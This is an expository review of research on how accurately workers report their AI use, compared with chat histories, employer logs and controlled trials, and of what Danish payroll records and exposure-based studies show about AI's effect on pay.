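Participants mostly understated how often they handed judgement to the AI. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide third, but it was the most common role in their histories. They ranked asking for different perspectives second, but it was second to last. When a role that hands over judgement was among a person's three most frequent, that person put it in the bottom three or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for roles in which the user only asks for help.

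People may not notice how often they let a chatbot decide, or may prefer not to see themselves as doing so. How the messages were classified could also explain part of the gap. Two human experts labelled a test sample of messages, and each agreed with the AI model on just under three quarters of them. Users may see little difference between "make a plan for tonight" and "what could I do tonight?", although the researchers count these as opposite kinds of request. Ninety-two percent of participants agreed that the report described their AI use accurately, but they had already read the researchers' interpretation.

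Forgetting over long periods is a less likely explanation, because the survey asked about the past six months and the result was the same when Cheng and colleagues restricted the histories to that period. The study covers personal questions, though, and workers may describe their work tasks more accurately.

A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), also found that people report how much they use a chatbot more accurately than how they use it. Voncken collected 93 survey responses and compared the answers of 24 respondents with the ChatGPT histories they donated. Time per session and activity on a typical day were similar in the survey and the histories, and respondents reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than their histories showed.

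Respondents' descriptions of their use differed much more from the histories. The share who said they typically wrote paragraph-length prompts was 54 percentage points higher than the share in the histories, where one-line prompts were far more common. The typical respondent also named two kinds of task, such as coding or translation, while the typical history covered four. People may remember the long request that opened a conversation and forget the short follow-up questions.

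For privacy reasons, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their history, so the agreement on how much people use ChatGPT is only between group averages. Matching averages can hide large individual errors, as they do for survey B in the example. With 24 people in each group, the averages are also uncertain.

Comparing group averages can reveal a large reporting error even when survey answers aren't linked to individual people's logs. In the Prolific study by Sehgal and colleagues, 11 to 14 percent of members reported ever having used AI on a study, but among weekly ChatGPT users who donated their histories, 68.4 percent had done so. In a follow-up survey, about 63 percent of members said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43 percent of all members had used AI on a study, about three times the share that reported it.

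The donors may not have been typical. They averaged almost 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT at least once. An AI model also decided which submissions counted, and a single mislabelled one was enough to count someone as having "ever" used it. These problems make the threefold gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Workers' answers and employers' logs

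Few studies link workers' answers about AI to records from an employer or a browser. The clearest example comes from Microsoft. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers, who plan products and coordinate the teams that build them. Of these, 885 answered and 731 let the researchers see their usage logs. The survey asked how often they used generative AI for work, and the logs recorded how many queries they had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in the company's office software.

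The rank correlation, which compares how the two sources order people, was 0.37, almost the same as the average for phones and other media. But here even accurate answers could have produced a low figure. The survey asked about all generative AI tools and the log covered only one, so a manager who worked mainly with another tool would seem to overstate their use. The survey also asked how often people used the tools, while the log counted queries, so someone who sends one query a day and someone who sends fifty would both truthfully answer "daily". Among those without staff to manage, 62 percent chose "daily or almost daily", so the survey could not rank them against one another.

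A correlation of 0.37 therefore probably understates how accurate the managers were. To correct an adoption rate, researchers need the share of users who said yes and the share of non-users who said yes, but Ulloa and colleagues published neither. They could hardly have estimated the second share, because almost nobody in the division said they never used AI.

Other workplace studies have only self-reports or only usage logs, or have both but cannot match them. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covers eleven teams in a software organisation and relies entirely on what people said, partly in interviews with a member of staff. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) relies on Copilot logs from several firms. The average worker who received Copilot used it in 41 percent of the study's weeks, and in 75 percent at the firm with the highest use.

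Researchers have to choose the period a survey covers in advance, but with a log of this kind they can calculate the rate of use for any period. About 41 percent of these workers used Copilot in an average week, but the share who used it at least once during the whole study must have been higher.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) used logs of AI coding agents at the software company JetBrains. These agents are programs that write and change software on an engineer's instructions. The paper also used a company survey of 412 employees covering the same weeks, but the survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match answers to the logs. Anonymity encourages people to admit how much or how little they use AI. An employer that wants candid answers it can check against logs has to persuade workers that none of their managers will see the linked data.

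### What the logs leave out

The JetBrains logs also show how a log can understate AI use. Of the 584 engineers who had worked on the company's main products, 406, or 70 percent, used a coding agent during the six weeks for which the logs had data. The system did not record chatbots or other assistants, so some of the remaining 178 engineers may have used AI every day. The share who used AI of any kind is therefore at least 70 percent and could be close to 100.

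An employer's log also leaves out a chatbot that a worker uses on a private phone. An exported ChatGPT history contains nothing from other services, and 76.5 percent of the donors in the Prolific study used another chatbot more than once a month. Neither kind of log shows the use of AI built into another company's email program or spreadsheet. If a log leaves out some of a person's AI use, that person's accurate answers look exaggerated.

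Logs can also overstate use. Parry and colleagues warn that some tracking tools record background activity as if the person were using the device, and that people may behave differently when they know software is tracking them. Counts of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies bill for, are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A coding agent sends the earlier conversation back to the model at every step, so the typical request at JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. The engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th, but probably didn't spend 71 times as long working with AI. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 percent more changes to the code.

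AI companies that publish statistics from their own logs have more data than any researcher, but those logs cover only their own customers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 workers use only company A's chatbot, 200 use only company B's, and 100 use both. Company A counts 400 users and company B counts 300. The true number of AI users is 600, so each company's count is too low and the sum of the two, 700, is too high. If workers then move from A to B, company A's logs will show a fall although nobody has stopped using AI. Companies also count accounts, so a person with a private account and a work account counts twice, and a log doesn't necessarily show whether a request was for someone's job.

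Donated histories avoid some of these problems, but few people donate. For *LLMs as Oracles*, 932 people started the first survey, 139 met the conditions, and 52 finished. In the Prolific study, 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later shared their record of submissions. Those 425 used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not share their record, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. This suggests that the last step did not select for heavier or lighter users, but the comparison leaves out everyone who did not donate a chat history.

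*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their conversations from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with users who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer, and told the chatbot more about themselves. The paper contradicts itself on whether heavier users were more likely to donate, which is the point that matters most for measuring use. Its text states that they were, but its regression results show that they were less likely.

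### Reported and measured time savings

Checking how much time people save is harder, because no log records how long the same work would have taken without AI, so researchers need an experiment. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or doing a sum. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks, it slowed them down by 10 seconds.

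People predicted their time working alone about right, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. With AI, they predicted 43 seconds but needed 86, spending about 49 writing the prompt and 38 dealing with the reply. In a related experiment, people also underestimated how often they would use the chatbot. They said they would prefer to use it for 33 percent of the tasks, while a separate group with access to a chatbot used it for 47 percent.

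The people who made these predictions had not done the tasks, while workers in a survey look back on finished work. The workers know roughly how long it took with AI and have to imagine how long it would have taken without. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about surveys of time savings. The tasks were also small, and AI may save much more time on work that takes hours.

The best-known test with real work is from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) later reported that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

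The slowdown no longer holds, because AI programming tools have improved greatly since then. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the original developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of their no-AI tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

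Selection also biases this result, but it hides a benefit instead of inflating one, because the people and tasks that probably gained most from AI dropped out of the trial.

Despite what its first trial had shown about self-reports, METR (2026) then surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers. The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The two figures can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an attractive data display in an hour instead of a week, but gain little from having it.

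Respondents also said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial found a slowdown. The two groups and the measures were different, so the results could both be correct. But some respondents seem to have exaggerated. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

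METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. The size of the error in other surveys is therefore unknown, including those in which American workers report saving 2.2 percent of their hours. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey. They knew about the 2025 result, and METR leans towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate, though it may also have made them too cautious.

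## Danish AI users and their payroll records

Workers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, but payroll records show what their employers paid them. Denmark's tax authorities collect these records every month. Economists Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen have linked them to surveys of AI use. They could then return to Krueger's question and ask whether AI users earn more because they use it.

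### The raw pay gap

AI users earn more than non-users. In Germany, *Artificial Intelligence* (Büchel and Monsef, 2024) found that AI use and higher pay went together at every level of education. The best estimates of the gap come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared workers who had used an AI chatbot for their job with non-users of the same sex and occupation and similar age and experience. The users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged AI use and about 4 percent more if it did not. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the gap at 7 percent for all users.

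Selection is an obvious possible explanation for higher pay among AI users. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that, in a 2024 German survey, workers who were increasing their use of AI had more complex jobs than non-users and more freedom to choose their tasks. Such jobs tend to pay well with or without AI.

Consultancies publicise a different figure, the extra pay that employers advertise for jobs requiring AI skills. It compares vacancies rather than workers, and the skill may be building AI systems, which few chatbot users can do. It can also have the same bias. If employers ask for AI skills mainly in adverts for well-paid jobs such as engineering, the figure includes the higher pay of those jobs, even if the skills earn nothing extra. The advertised premium is therefore weak evidence of what an office worker gains by using a chatbot.

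### Surveys linked to payroll records

In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to take part in a survey for Humlum and Vestergaard. It chose them from 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up at least one typical task:

- accountants, financial advisers and legal professionals
- software developers and IT support specialists
- marketing professionals and journalists
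- customer support, human resources and office staff
- teachers

About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces completed each round. Respondents saw a list of chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and said whether and how often they had used each one for work. They also reported what their employer thought of AI use, how much time chatbots saved them, and whether chatbots had changed their pay.

Because Statistics Denmark drew the survey sample from official registers, it could match each respondent's answers to their monthly earnings, hours and occupation back to 2008. The data include pay from before ChatGPT existed, both for people who later used it and for people who did not. The registers also record pay accurately, which surveys often do not.

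Only about 22 percent of the people invited are in the 2024 data. To test whether keen AI users were more willing to answer, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the lottery prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes raised the response rate from 20 to 23 percent. Reported AI use at work was about 2 percentage points lower in the two groups offered the largest prizes than in the group offered the smallest, so enthusiasts may be slightly over-represented. The groups' other answers were much the same.

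### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed over the same period. One group received a treatment and the other did not, and the second group's change stands in for what would have happened to the first without the treatment:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

The following figures for monthly pay are invented.

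| | November 2020 | November 2022 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 40,670 kr | 43,600 kr | 47,950 kr |
| Non-users | 38,000 kr | 40,000 kr | 43,200 kr |
| Gap in log pay | 0.068 | 0.086 | 0.104 |

A survey in November 2024 would show a gap of 0.104 log points, or 11 percent. But the gap was already 0.086 when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the difference-in-differences estimate is the growth since then, 0.018, or just under 2 percent.

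Even this estimate could be too high. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the pay of both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. In the example, the gap had also grown by 0.018 in the two years before ChatGPT. If it would have kept growing at that rate without AI, the effect of AI is zero.

Like the fixed-effects studies of computers, the calculation cancels out each worker's lasting advantages. The main improvement is that the Danish records are monthly, while the French and British studies had only two or three observations of each worker. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore check whether future users' earnings were already growing faster than other workers' before ChatGPT's release. Every worker also got access to ChatGPT on the same day, which gives the comparison a clear starting date.

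### No detectable effect on pay

Danish AI users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT's release, and their pay was already growing slightly faster, so chatbots cannot explain any later widening of the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on hourly wages, hours worked or the chance of having a job. They compare their findings with Krueger's computer wage premium and DiNardo and Pischke's criticism of it. AI users earn more, but the difference disappears once the method accounts for how they already differed from non-users.

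The two versions of the study agree on the result but differ in how large an effect they rule out.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Last month of payroll records | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Comparison group | All non-users | Non-users whose employers did not encourage AI |
| Pay gap at a single date | 7% for all users | 9% with encouragement, 4% without |
| Estimated effect of AI on pay | About zero | About zero |
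| Largest effect the main estimate allows | 1% | 2% |
| Largest effect the month-by-month estimates allow | 2% | 3% |
| Average time savings that users reported | 2.8% | 3.0% |

The limit rose from 1 to 2 percent even though the newer version has six more months of data. Changes in method could explain the increase. The 2026 version estimates a separate effect for each year instead of one for the whole period, and it compares users with a smaller group of non-users, both of which make the estimates less precise. The wider range is not a sign that an effect has begun to appear.

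The main estimate subtracts the trend in users' pay, which helps if the trend is unrelated to AI. But the regression estimates that trend from the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT, so part of a slowly growing effect can be counted as trend and subtracted. Humlum and Vestergaard's results on job changes show how much this can matter. By December 2024, users were working more hours in recently entered occupations than non-users were, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. With the trend subtracted, the average estimate for 2024 was 1.3 percent. If AI affects pay gradually, the limit of 3 percent is safer than the limit of 2 percent.

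### Time saved and pay

The reported saving of about 3 percent of users' working hours is calculated from two survey answers, how often someone uses a chatbot and how much time they save on the days they use it. Someone who saves between 15 minutes and an hour on those days is counted as saving 37.5 minutes. A weekly user is counted as using a chatbot one workday in five, so their saving is 37.5 ÷ 5 = 7.5 minutes per eight-hour day, or 1.6 percent. A daily user who reports saving more than an hour is counted as saving 90 minutes, or 19 percent. In the 2025 version, the average ranged from 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools did not encourage AI to 6.8 percent for marketing professionals whose employers did.

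These savings are far below the gains of 15 percent or more found in experiments. Humlum told Fortune (2025) that the experiments had mostly studied the occupations where chatbots save the most time. He added that the effect on output depends on whether workers spend the saved time on productive tasks. In the survey, 85 percent of those who saved time said they used it for other tasks, and fewer than one in ten said they took more breaks or leisure.

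The payroll records suggest that pay did not rise in step with the time saved. The main estimate's range excludes a 3 percent effect, which would match the reported saving, but includes effects of up to 2 percent, or two thirds of it. Workers' answers suggest that much less reached their pay. In the 2026 version, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not changed their earnings. From survey answers, Humlum and Vestergaard calculated in 2025 that only 3 to 7 percent of the time saved turned into higher pay. At 7 percent, a 3 percent saving would raise pay by 0.2 percent, which they acknowledge the payroll data could not detect.

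### Employers who encouraged AI

Like the fixed-effects studies of computers, difference-in-differences cannot remove the effects of changes that happen at the same time as the treatment, such as a promotion. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used variation in employers' policies, which individual workers did not choose.

About 43 percent of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. In the 2025 version, 83 percent of these workers had used one for their job, compared with 47 percent of similar workers who were not encouraged. Given this gap of 36 percentage points, if using a chatbot raised pay by 5 percent, average pay should have grown 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 percent more among encouraged workers than among the rest. It grew at the same rate in both groups.

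Some encouraged workers never used AI and many of the others did, so the effect on individual users could be larger than the difference in average pay between the two groups. A 1 percent difference in average pay would correspond to an effect of 1 ÷ 0.36 = 2.8 percent on those who used a chatbot only because their employer encouraged it.

The comparison is also valid only if employers' policies are unrelated to other changes in pay. Employers that encouraged AI were somewhat more productive and more often private, but the characteristics in the registers explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Because keen users might notice their employer's encouragement more than others do, Humlum and Vestergaard measured encouragement by what a worker's colleagues reported. The results for workplaces stayed the same.

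But encouragement can affect pay in ways other than through use. In Humlum and Vestergaard's theoretical model, firms that bear the cost of encouraging AI use pay their staff slightly less for the same skill, which could hide a gain from using it. In 2025 they described the encouragement policies as close to an experiment, but in 2026 they said more cautiously that the policies are arguably less related to workers' careers than personal choices are.

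### What payroll data leave open

The Danish registers solve the problem of measuring pay, but AI use is still measured by survey. In the 2024 round, 64 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for work at least a few times, 35 percent used one at least weekly and 16 percent used one daily. The main estimate counts all 64 percent as users. If chatbots had raised the pay of daily users by 6 percent and nobody else's, the average effect would be 6 × 16 ÷ 64 = 1.5 percent, which the study could not rule out. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore looked separately at daily users and at those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Neither group's pay had grown unusually, though the estimates for smaller groups are less precise.

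Misreporting would widen the range too. Suppose that 64 percent of workers really use AI, that a fifth of users deny it and that 5 percent of non-users claim it. The measured effect would then be 0.69 of the true effect, so a limit of 2 percent on the measured effect would imply a limit of 2.9 percent on the true one. That is almost as large as the reported time savings. These error rates are assumptions, since nobody has compared the Danish answers with usage logs. The survey asked whether people had ever used specific products, which is easier to answer accurately than a question about minutes of use.

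The survey also did not record when people started using chatbots. Someone who first tried one in October 2024 counts as a user for the whole period after ChatGPT's release, so the estimates include months before many users had started. Humlum and Vestergaard respond that people who were already using ChatGPT in the 2023 survey had seen no unusual pay growth either.

A more serious objection is that two years may be too short. Most workers in the study negotiate pay once a year, so someone who started using a chatbot in 2023 had one or two chances to ask for more by December 2024. Wage-setting differs greatly between the occupations, which allows a partial test. Central agreements set the pay of nearly all teachers who are covered by a collective agreement, while software developers' pay is almost always settled within the firm. If rigid pay rules were the reason no effect appeared, there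 should have been one among developers, but the pay of developers who used chatbots did not grow differently from that of non-users. In 2025, however, the estimates for single occupations could generally exclude only effects above 6 percent.

Humlum and Vestergaard report that individual earnings varied a lot over the period, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points after controls. Earnings can therefore change, but part of this variation comes from changes in hours and employer, so the variation is weak evidence that an employer will quickly reward a new skill.

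They discuss several reasons why pay may not have responded. Employers who have not endorsed AI may be unwilling to reward its use, and workers may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs easier. Workers may also exaggerate the gains. They doubt that exaggeration is the full explanation, because the same people who report saving time also say their pay has not changed.

Users did differ from non-users on one outcome. They were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other Danes' earnings. The authors accept that chatbots may have helped people into better jobs, or that people in new jobs may have found chatbots especially useful. The 12 points also overstate any effect of AI, because people often switch occupation for better pay and the comparison is with everyone employed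 at both dates, most of whom did not switch.

All these results describe the tools of 2023 and 2024 and how workers used them. AI use has since spread, and at least for programming the tools have improved greatly. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a short summary of the 2026 paper, calls it an open question whether and how productivity gains will eventually reach pay.

### Exposure in place of use

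Other economists give each occupation an exposure score, usually the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and compare pay in occupations with high and low scores. Researchers calculate these scores from job descriptions rather than surveys of AI use, so workers can't misreport them.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, did this for American industries that rely on knowledge work, such as finance and information. Their method is also difference-in-differences, but with occupations in place of workers and degrees of exposure in place of users and non-users. For 2025, the coefficient on exposure was −0.083 log points. The occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure scored about 0.6 higher than the one at the 10th, so its median wage fell relative to the other's by

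100 × (exp(−0.083 × 0.6) − 1) = −4.9 percent

The equivalent figure for 2024 was −6.7 percent, so the estimated decline had become smaller. Employment did not change detectably. In a second dataset, built from online professional profiles and job advertisements, the decline by 2026 was 8.7 percent for advertised wages and 10.8 percent for starting wages, and it was largest in junior positions. New hires' pay should react first, but the data company estimates many starting wages from job titles and other sources, so the figure for advertised wages is more reliable.

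These estimates are compatible with the Danish ones. If AI reduced demand for translators and the pay of all translators fell by 5 percent, whether or not they used it, an exposure study would find the decline but a comparison of users with non-users would find no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard replied to this objection with several checks. The 11 occupations they studied kept a steady share of about 20 percent of all Danish earnings before and after ChatGPT, and 99.5 percent of non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. These results make a large loss shared by users and non-users unlikely in Denmark until 2024.

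Azar and colleagues acknowledge that exposure measures which occupations AI could affect, not which workers or firms use it. Other shocks to office jobs after 2022, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in remote work, can therefore look like effects of AI. The decline remained when Azar and colleagues controlled for how suitable each occupation was for remote work and compared occupations within the same industry or firm. They caution that these controls rule out some other explanations but not all.

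Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the 11 occupations exposed to AI in Denmark fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8 percent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of young workers more than other workplaces did, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall. A study that measured exposure rather than use could still attribute the fall to AI. However, firms might have hired fewer young people because they expected AI to replace them later, which a comparison based on adoption would miss.

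The sign of the result also depends on whether a study compares pay levels or pay growth. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found that more exposed American workers earned slightly more, since AI is most relevant to well-paid jobs that require a lot of education. Azar and colleagues found that pay in such jobs had grown more slowly. An occupation can have both higher pay and slower pay growth, and neither shows what a worker gains by using AI.

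### A pencil test for AI

To repeat the pencil test, a researcher would need a survey that records pay, AI use and the use of at least one other object that is common in the same jobs but cannot raise pay. Pencils no longer work because almost everyone uses them, but a height-adjustable desk might. The researcher would run the same regression separately for AI and the desk. If desk users also earned 9 percent more, the AI gap would probably reflect office jobs and the people who hold them. If desk users did much the same work as AI users but earned no more than others, the AI gap would be harder to dismiss.

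The Danish payroll records already contain another placebo test. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, people who would later use chatbots already earned more than those who would not, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that gap. Bell's similar test of British computer users found a gap of only 0.02 to 0.03 log points ten years earlier, much smaller than the later premium, whereas in Denmark the whole gap was there beforehand. A placebo test using desks can show that a method is biased, but the earlier pay gap also shows by how much, as long as the bias did not change after ChatGPT's release.

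Some placebo tests cannot show whether other differences between workers explain a result. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that wages fell in neighbourhoods with more exposure to AI. The researchers then shuffled the exposure scores randomly among neighbourhoods 500 times, and the resulting estimates centred on zero. This shows that chance alone would rarely produce the result. But shuffling also breaks the link between exposure and related factors such as education or type of employer, so an estimate entirely due to those factors would still pass the test. The pencil test avoids this problem because pencil users keep their own jobs and characteristics.

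Nobody appears to have published a pencil test for AI, but German data may make one possible. BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, lists the 2024 wave of its employment survey among the sources on AI use at work. That survey is the successor to the one DiNardo and Pischke analysed. Hall's *IT skills* uses the new wave to study which computer skills jobs require, but not what those jobs pay. The survey behind *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (2025) is another candidate. It covered about 9,800 German employees in 2024 and included other workplace technologies as well as AI.
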